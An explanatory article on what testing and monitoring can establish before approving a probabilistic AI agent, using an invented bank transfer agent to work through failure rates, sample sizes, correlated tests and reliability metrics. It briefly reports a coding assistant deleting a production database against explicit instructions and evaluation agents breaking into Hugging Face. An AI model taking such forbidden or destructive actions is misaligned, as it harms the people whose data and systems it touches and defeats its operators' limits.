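# What testing and monitoring can establish before a probabilistic AI system is approved for deployment

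## What approval means for a system whose outputs vary

A probabilistic AI system draws its output for a given input from a probability distribution, so repeated runs can differ. The most familiar kind is the language model, which writes text one small piece at a time. Another kind is the agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. If you ask a language model the same question twice, the wording of the answer will usually change, which is mostly harmless, but sometimes the substance changes too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York City chatbot for businesses that in 2024 gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

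Somebody has to approve a probabilistic AI system before it works on real people's money, records or machines. One passed test is not enough evidence for approval, because the system may fail the same test on the next run. The approver has to accept a claim about roughly how often the system fails, how badly, and under what conditions.

An invented example, a bank's transfer agent, makes the vocabulary concrete. The agent reads payment requests, works out whom to pay and how much, and sends the money. It makes 20,000 transfers a day, or 7.3 million a year, and nobody can recall a transfer once it is sent.

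The agent's output distribution gives the probability of each thing it may do, either for one payment request or across all the requests it will receive. Its failure rate is the probability of a defined failure per unit of exposure, such as an action, a task, an hour or a mile. Here the natural unit is one transfer, and a failure might be money sent to the wrong account. If the hypothetical agent failed once in 100,000 transfers, it would score 99.999% on a test and misdirect 73 payments a year. Most of those might be small, but one in the tail, the rare and most harmful part of the distribution of outcomes, could empty a company's account. A grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model, must also determine which transfers count as failures.

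### Where the variation comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input should always give the same output.

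Setting a language model's temperature to zero often doesn't make it give the same answer every time. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

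The answers vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch's size affects that order. Other users' requests can therefore change the answer to the same question. When the engineers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system ran slower. In a separate trial, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

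*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined how token probabilities varied between runs in four small models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Because the study measured absolute changes, it could miss important changes in rare harmful actions, even for an agent that nearly always assigns a high probability to the right action. If the probability of a harmful choice rose from one in a million to two in a million, it would look unchanged on this measure, although the harm would occur twice as often.

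Buyers of a commercial model may be unable to lower its temperature setting. Anthropic tells users of its Claude Fable 5.2 model to omit temperature and two related sampling settings, and its service returns an error for some values of these settings.

Agents magnify small differences, because each step depends on everything the agent has written or read so far. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on 500 software repair tasks. They ran three coding models in twelve set-ups, ten times per set-up, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a single set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two attempts at the same task typically diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and then followed different strategies.

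The averages don't show how much results vary between attempts. One agent in that experiment solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The three models are not among today's leaders and the percentages will become outdated, but the mechanism applies to any agent that builds on its own earlier output. Which figure matters depends on the job. A programmer can discard four bad attempts and keep the good one, so 52.9% fairly describes how useful the agent is to them. That figure doesn't apply to the invented transfer agent, which has only one attempt at each payment.

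Suppose the bank paid for fully repeatable software. Each payment request would then have one fixed treatment, right or wrong. The agent would still fail at unpredictable moments, for a reason that engineers of conventional software have long understood. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a conventional program does not wear out as hardware does. For each input it is simply correct or incorrect. But the world supplies the inputs in an order nobody controls, so the errors arrive at random all the same. If each input has the same probability p of triggering a failure, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

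1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the invented agent has about a 2% chance of failing on any given day and a better than 99.9% chance of failing at least once within a year.

A language model has both kinds of randomness at once, and they call for different tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

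The within-question part comes from sampling different answers to one fixed question. The between-question part comes from some questions being harder than others.

Two hypothetical versions of the transfer agent show why this matters to an approver. Version A has a 1% chance of failing on every request. Version B always fails on a particular 1% of requests, say those that name two accounts, and never fails on the rest. Both have a failure rate of 1% and a total variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. In version A, all of the variance lies within questions, so running one test request many times would reveal the problem. In version B, it all lies between questions, so repeating a request would give the same result every time, and the agent would score perfectly on a test set with no two-account requests. Version B is also much easier to manage once someone has found the pattern, since the bank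 can send those requests to a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy scores do not distinguish an agent that fails on an identifiable group of tasks from one that fails unpredictably at the same rate.

Real models' results vary both between attempts at the same question and from one question to another. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets of puzzles on which the language models tested averaged roughly 83%. It reports that results on the puzzles about simple tables were steadier from one attempt to the next, while results on the logic puzzles varied less from question to question. The report also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a wider margin of uncertainty. Reported scores often don't make clear which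 is meant. An approver nearly always wants to know about the wider population, since customers will not send the test questions.

An agent's environment also varies, including the computers it runs on, the tools it calls and the data those tools return. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources each attempt could use. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the tightest limit. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. The rest appeared once the agent had more than about three times the recommended resources, because it could then finish solutions that had previously run out of memory. Rabanser and colleagues note that, outside the laboratory, tool suppliers change their interfaces and database owners rearrange their data.

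Environmental change is harder to account for at approval than the first two kinds of variation. More runs and more test inputs will average those out, but testing in March can't cover a tool that changes in May. Ordinary variation also makes such a change harder to spot. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and the company at first had difficulty distinguishing users' complaints from normal variation in feedback.

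### Actions that cannot be undone

How much a failure rate matters depends on what happens after a failure. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect at acceptable cost in the time available.

An agent that drafts a letter and gets it wrong has done almost nothing. The user deletes the draft, at the cost of a few seconds' reading. An agent that refunds the wrong customer has done something a company can usually reverse, if it notices before the customer has spent the money and if the sum is worth a clerk's afternoon. The refund is reversible for a while and then gradually stops being so. An agent that deletes a database of which no backup exists has destroyed the only copy, and no budget brings the records back. (Deletion is a practical worry: Replit's coding assistant wiped a production database in July 2025 against explicit instructions.)

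Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on the systems around it as well as on the action itself. With a nightly backup, most deleted data can be restored, and a one-hour delay before settlement would make many of the hypothetical agent's transfers recoverable. The agent is a hard case because its transfers are stipulated to be irrevocable, which rules out that kind of safeguard.

For reversible actions, an average is often a good enough measure, because people can find and correct the errors and treat the corrections as an operating expense. For irreversible actions, rare but severe failures start to matter more than the average. Rabanser and colleagues observe that safety engineers assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences, and may prefer a component that often fails harmlessly to one that fails rarely but catastrophically. A single pass rate cannot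 reflect that preference, because it counts a misspelt payment reference and a huge financial loss equally.

### Two ways to be wrong

An approver has to decide under uncertainty, and so may release a bad system or hold back a good one. Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, and Butler and Finelli use the same terms for software. The names reflect who usually suffers from each mistake, which is the customer when a bad system is released and the developer when a good one is held back.

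Rejecting a good system can also harm the public. If the hypothetical bank rejects a good transfer agent, its clerks will keep making the payments, and clerks misdirect money too. An approver can't judge the harm of a refusal without knowing the clerks' error rate. But when actions are irreversible, a wrong approval is harder to correct than a wrong refusal. The bank can correct a wrong refusal by testing again next month, after losing a month's benefit, but withdrawing a wrongly approved agent doesn't reverse the transfers it has already made.

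With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter pass mark lowers the risk of approving a bad system but raises the risk of rejecting a good one. Only more or better evidence lowers both, and the amount needed grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls. Many published scores would not support even a modest decision. Scores from identical set-ups can differ by several points, so Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of two or three points from a single run may be noise. A bank that replaced a working agent because of such a gain might end up with one that is no better, or slightly worse.

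Repeating a faulty test can make its result more precise, but it doesn't correct the error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, were broken. The estimate comes from an audit by OpenAI, which uses evaluations in its own deployment and safety decisions.

An approval also covers only one version of the system within an operating domain, meaning the inputs, users, tools and conditions for which the approver has accepted the claim. If the invented bank tested its agent only on domestic payments in one currency, the results lend little support to the claim for foreign payments. A new version of the underlying model raises the same doubt, even if the bank has changed nothing else.

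### The usual order of evidence

Developers usually gather evidence in stages, beginning where a failure hurts nobody and moving towards real use as their confidence grows. Offline tests give the candidate system prepared tasks in a closed environment. Replay runs the candidate on stored real inputs and records what it does. In a shadow deployment, the candidate runs on real inputs alongside the live system, and engineers record its outputs but never act on them. In a canary release, the candidate serves a small share of real users or actions before the rest. After full release, behavioural monitoring measures what the system does while it runs, to detect failures or changes.

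| Stage | Are the inputs real? | Do the actions take effect? | Who bears the harm of a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mostly not; testers write or select them | No | Nobody outside the test |
| Replay or shadow deployment | Yes, stored or live | No | Nobody, as long as the outputs stay unused |
| Canary release | Yes | Yes, for a small share | The people in that share, and anyone their actions affect |
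| Full release with monitoring | Yes | Yes | Any user, and anyone the actions affect |

Evaluation schemes differ. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, for example, describes three layers in NIST's ARIA evaluation programme: tests of the model, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and field testing with human users.

Each stage in the table is more realistic than the one above it. Through the second row, wrong outputs are only logged, but from the third row onwards they can affect customers. If the invented bank then gave its agent a canary share of 1%, the agent would make 200 real transfers a day, all of them final. Engineers can end a canary release within minutes of seeing a problem, but that doesn't reverse the transfers already made, so an approver may also require a gate, a check that must pass before the system carries out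 an action, from the first live transfer onwards.

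## Stating the claim and working out how much evidence it needs

A test can only support a claim that some result would refute. "The agent is reliable" doesn't qualify, because no particular number of misdirected payments contradicts it. A testable claim names the failure, the unit of exposure, the operating domain, the highest failure rate the approver will accept (the bound) and the confidence the evidence must give. For the invented transfer agent, it might read:

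> On domestic payment requests in one currency, with the bank's current tools, the agent sends money to the wrong account or in the wrong amount in at most one transfer in 7.3 million, at 95% confidence.

Even this wording misses some mistakes. If the agent pays the same invoice twice, both payments reach the right account in the right amount, so neither counts as a failure. The bank should look for such omissions before testing starts, because once the results are in, every decision about a doubtful case will raise or lower the agent's score. The claim also ignores the size of a mistake, so the bank could add a second claim with a stricter limit on failures for large transfers, which would need its own evidence.

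The choice of unit can change what a test record supports. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where a clean record is one in which the agent never succeeds. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each step. The paper calculates how many attempts at a step the agent could make in the real world with at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, at 97.5% confidence. The record supports up to 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted calculation) if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps the steps it has already passed.

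As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a claim at 95% confidence after a failure-free test means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of that length would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the agent meets the bound. More generally, a method for calculating upper bounds at 95% confidence gives a bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repeated tests.

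A test may not produce enough evidence to pass or fail a system, so *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, also allows a verdict of "inconclusive". In its worked example, an agent must pass at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the lower confidence limit on its pass rate is only 78.9%. The agent may well be good enough, but those 50 trials don't establish that it is. If the agent can take irreversible actions, an approver would sensibly ask for more testing before approving it.

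### The zero-failure rule

Suppose each test case is an independent draw from the agent's real work, with the same probability p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is at the bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

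n ≈ 3/p

If a system passes n test cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, or 0.3% for a thousand cases. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about 4,600 as the number of failure-free trials needed to support a failure probability of one in a thousand.

The usual error bars on test scores are uninformative when a system passes every test. The standard formula multiplies the pass rate by the failure rate, so a perfect score gives a margin of error of zero, whether the test had ten cases or ten million. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for test sets with fewer than a few hundred data points.

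If the test plan allows one failure, the chances of zero and one failure must together be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This gives n ≈ 4.74/p. The longer test is less likely to reject a good system. An agent whose true failure rate is a tenth of the bound has a 26% chance of failing the zero-failure test, but an 8% chance of failing the test that allows one failure.

The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose the bank starts with the zero-failure test, sees one failure, and extends the run to 4.74/p, hoping to see no more. An agent exactly at the bound would then have two ways to pass, which would raise its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise warn that if someone using their method chooses a rule after seeing results, its error rate must be recalculated.

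### The transfer agent's target

If the bank will accept an average of one wrong transfer a year, p can be at most 1/7,300,000, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The zero-failure rule requires about 22 million failure-free cases, which is three years of traffic. A test that allows one failure needs about 35 million cases.

The three years don't depend on how busy the agent is. If it makes N transfers in some period and the bank accepts one expected failure in that period, then p is 1/N and 3/p is 3N. **Showing at most one expected failure over a period takes about three failure-free periods.**

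| Wrong transfers the bank accepts, on average | Highest failure rate per transfer | Failure-free cases needed | Equivalent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | 3 days |
| One a month | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 million | 3 months |
| One a year | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 22 million | 3 years |
| One in ten years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 219 million | 30 years |

A bound of one wrong transfer a year on average still allows more than one in some years. An agent exactly at that bound has a 63% chance of at least one wrong transfer in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more.

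Short trials support very little. Littlewood cites a simple argument that a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. By this argument, if the bank's system completed a one-month trial without a failure, it would have only an even chance of completing a second month without one.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied this kind of reasoning in 1993 to software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. Engineers had traditionally asked such systems to have a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for a flight of one to ten hours. For a ten-hour flight, that works out at one failure in about ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure depends on how many copies run at once:

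| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are the shortest possible tests, and one failure is too little data for a sound decision. Testing 10,000 copies until three failures occur would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

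Software developers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program, whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. For a control system that handles ten inputs a second, the aircraft target allows a failure rate of only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted line reached that level after 23 fixes, but the remaining bugs would by then appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

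Littlewood explains that bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data from nine IBM products, roughly a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of use.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the last change was harmful, a trend line won't show it until the next failure. Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only failure-free running since the last fix. If the hypothetical bank followed that rule and rewrote its agent's instructions after a failure in month 30, its three years would start again.

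### How far parallel testing helps

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that acts less often can have a higher failure rate per action and still meet the same target per flight. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that acts once an hour needs 31.7 years, and one that acts once a month needs 16 days. They doubted this would help much in practice, because systems that act rarely usually take longer to process each input, and someone must also check each answer.

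AI agents fit the exception better than aircraft controls do. The invented agent makes a transfer about every four seconds, which isn't slow, but its target per action is about 50 million times looser than the aircraft system's target per input. It is also easy to copy, so the bank could run many tests at once. If each test took 30 seconds, 1,000 copies would finish 22 million tests in under eight days. If the agent made only 20 transfers a day, the same yearly target would need 22,000 tests.

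So computing time need not stop the bank from meeting the rule, but finding the test cases is harder. The bank receives only 7.3 million real requests a year, and it needs to know the right payment for each one. If the grader misjudges even one case in a million, its errors will outnumber the failures the test is meant to detect. Running each of last year's requests three times would give 22 million runs, but repeated runs of the same request are not independent tests.

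### The driving calculation

Road tests are harder to speed up because a vehicle has to physically drive every mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers in the United States. The times in brackets assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

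| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

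The first row follows from the zero-failure rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A larger fleet would cover the same distance in less time. Under the same assumptions, 3,000 cars would take about five months. Evidence from before the road test can also change the required distance. Zhao and colleagues put it at 69 million or 476 million miles, depending on how confident the assessor already was.

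The bottom row applies when the reason for replacing people with a machine is that the machine is better. Showing a 20% improvement takes about 40 times as many miles as the failure-free test. By the same formula, if the invented bank's clerks misdirect 100 payments a year, showing that the agent is 20% better would take about 9 million transfers, or 15 months of traffic. It would take 124 years if the clerks misdirect only one payment a year.

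These figures assume ideal conditions, in which nothing changes and every test is relevant. A contributor to a system safety mailing list argued in December 2025, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that this makes the calculation a useful check, because a claim is overoptimistic if the evidence for it would be too weak even under ideal conditions. Passing the check isn't enough, though, because real tests depart from those conditions in ways that can make millions of results very weak evidence.

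### Tests that don't match the work

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure an accuracy of about 94%. Another who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures will measure 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy for a random German cat or dog is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the cat and dog results to match those proportions.

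Weighting works only for kinds of input that somebody thought to test. If the hypothetical agent always fails on requests that name two accounts, even 22 million passes on other requests won't reveal it. Filling the test set with difficult requests would make such a flaw easier to find, but the failure rate on those tests would not be the agent's failure rate in deployment.

The software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the software was tested intensively, but the tests did not match the mix of demands the plant would produce, so assessors couldn't calculate a failure rate from them. After considering other evidence as well, the experts agreed to support only a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. A reassessment of the whole plant's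 safety found that this was good enough.

### Tests that repeat one another

A tester who needs 10,000 payment requests may write 100 and ask a language model to paraphrase each one 100 times. But if the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle most of the others correctly too, so each new paraphrase adds less information than a new request would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a sliding scale for groups of related questions, which runs from counting every question in full when the results within a group are unrelated to counting the whole group as one observation when they always agree.

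A standard formula puts a number on this. If N tests come in groups of m, they carry about as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if the agent fails at random on any request, and 1 if it treats every paraphrase of a request alike.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation by running agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that call for reasoning and tool use. Their values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. They come from repeated runs of identical questions and from models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they only illustrate what paraphrased payment requests might show. Here is what 10,000 clean tests, in 100 groups of 100, would be worth to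 the invented bank:

| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong transfers a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |
| 0.304 | 322 | 0.9% | 186 |
| 0.774 | 129 | 2.3% | 465 |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 600 |

These bounds are rough because the formula describes the precision of an average rather than the chance of seeing no failures. Also, if every test passes, the results don't vary, so the bank can't estimate the correlation from them. It would have to use a value from another test or make the safest assumption, which is to count only the 100 original requests.

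Adding paraphrases soon stops helping. Each group of paraphrases is worth at most 1/ρ independent tests, so at a correlation of 0.5, even a million paraphrases of the 100 requests would be worth no more than 200 independent tests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar limit when language models rated the same item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

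With a fixed number of runs, testing more cases is usually better than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when results vary much more between questions than between attempts at the same question, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each. An analyst who repeats questions has to group the answers to each one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups, because treating repeated answers as independent understates the error.

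### Flaws that strike every copy at once

Tests can also share a hidden cause unrelated to their wording. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues imagine a condition that is present on a fraction r of occasions and, when present, makes every attempt at a dangerous step succeed. If r is 1%, tests of single attempts on fresh occasions will show a 1% success rate. Assuming that attempts are independent would put the chance of two successes in a row on the same occasion at 1 in 10,000. The true chance is 1 in 100, because the condition that makes the first attempt succeed also makes the second succeed.

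For the invented bank, the hidden cause might be a supplier changing the format of its account data. Every copy of the agent runs the same model with the same instructions, so every copy may misread the new format on the same day. When testing for that kind of flaw, the bank should count days rather than transfers. The eight-day parallel test described earlier would include 22 million runs but only eight days of conditions. Even if all eight days were clean and days were independent, the bank could conclude only that fewer than about 31% of days are bad.

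Using several different systems reduces failures less than one might expect. Suppose three programs vote on each decision and each fails once in a million times. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether programs do fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood gives two reasons: programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody. A test of practical length also cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures are a thousand times more common than they would be under independence, yet a century of testing would probably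 reveal none.

### When a perfect record becomes suspicious

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that another failure-free test can make an approver less confident. In its example, an assessor begins 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The assessor also allows some chance that one test result makes the same result more likely on the next test. As failure-free tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs rises for a while and then falls.

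A system that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about ten times in a million independent tests, and the chance of no failures is about one in 22,000. If a million tests produce no failures, it starts to look more likely that the test cases are unusually easy or that the grader is missing failures. A bad system would pass indefinitely in either case, so more tests of the same kind can't rule out these explanations.

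If the software might be completely free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might be, confidence levels off instead of declining, because faultless software would also produce an endless clean record. With 70% initial confidence in perfection and a 10% chance that results come in runs, confidence would never exceed about 87.5%. Salako and Zhao do not allow for this possibility in autonomous vehicles, whose machine-learning software nobody can expect to be faultless. Nobody can expect a language-model agent to be faultless either.

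A few failures can help build confidence in a system. In the vehicle example, confidence can approach certainty after some failures if enough successful miles follow. An isolated failure shows that the test can detect failures and that one failure doesn't always lead to another. The invented bank could get part of that reassurance sooner by adding deliberately wrong transfers to the test records and checking whether the grader flags them. This would reveal a grader that misses errors, but not a set of requests that is too easy.

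## Tests before any live traffic

Tests are too easy when every request is neatly worded and every tool works. Real customers make typing errors, and real databases time out. Testers can add these problems while the agent is still handling fake money.

The invented bank would do this in a sandbox, a copy of its payment system with no connection to the real one. The isolation matters because a test can itself cause harm. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident METR examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

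### Making the tests harder

Rabanser and colleagues describe a procedure that the bank could largely copy. They ran each task five times without changing anything, which gave a normal success rate and showed how often the result varied. Then they ran the tasks again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and an altered environment.

The study used a language model to write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and missing words. A hypothetical request to "pay Harrow Ltd £4,200 on Friday for invoice 118" might become "harrow inv 118, 4200, fri pls". Paraphrases add little to the number of independent tests, but they show whether wording alone can change a payment. The study's software discarded only very short versions, so the bank should have somebody check that each version still names the same payee and amount. Otherwise the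 bank may mark the agent down for correctly following an instruction that was reworded wrongly.

To simulate broken tools, the researchers put software between the agent and its tools that interfered with 20% of calls. Three-quarters of the faults were timeouts, server errors or refusals because of too many requests. In the published pseudocode, the software then makes up to three attempts to recover, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls:

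0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

The test was mild, which may help explain why most models scored close to the maximum. In the pseudocode, the tool never runs when a simulated call fails, which leaves out the fault a bank should fear most. A real payment service can send the money and then time out before confirming it, so an agent that tries again will pay twice.

The researchers altered the environment by changing the format of the tools' answers but not their content, such as giving a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. The bank could similarly switch its invoice data from pounds to pence, with the unit correctly labelled. An agent that ignored the label would send a hundred times too much.

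For each of these tests, the bank should record not only whether the agent passed, but also how much money it misdirected, whether anyone could have recovered that money, and which rules the agent broke. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes the right booking but skips the identity check. The final database looks correct, but a thief could exploit the missing check.

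### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated runs lead to two very different scores. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but only about a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). The bank needs the second kind of score because its transfers are final. If the hypothetical agent gets a customer's monthly rent payment right 99% of the time, it still has an 11% chance of getting at least one wrong in a year.

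These formulas apply to a single task. Applying them to an average over many tasks can mislead, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 90% on both measures, however large k is. For the coding agent that averaged 34.4% in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the formulas would predict at least one success in five attempts on 88% of tasks and five successes on 0.5%. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. Testers should therefore calculate the score for each task and average the results.

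Five runs are also too few to show that the agent is reliable on any particular task. If the agent has a 5% chance of misdirecting a certain payment on each run, it will complete five runs without making that mistake 77% of the time.

### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, is the most complete attempt so far to measure these properties together. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

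| Dimension | Metric | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faulty tools, divided by normal accuracy |
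| | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with paraphrases, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
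| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that have one |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest ones. The agents attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers.

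Accuracy rose much more than reliability over those two years. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But the contrast depends partly on the scale, because reliability scores started high and had less room to rise. The least reliable agent is 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable is 0.13 short, which is a substantial difference.

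An agent can score high on consistency and still perform badly. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent, and the agent with 16.7% accuracy has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the other fourteen. The researchers have also corrected this metric. The old formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, whereas the new one gives a score of 0.36 for four successes in five.

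The individual metrics are more useful to an approver than the overall score. Most models still performed well with faulty tools and altered formats, but some did considerably worse when the instructions were reworded. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

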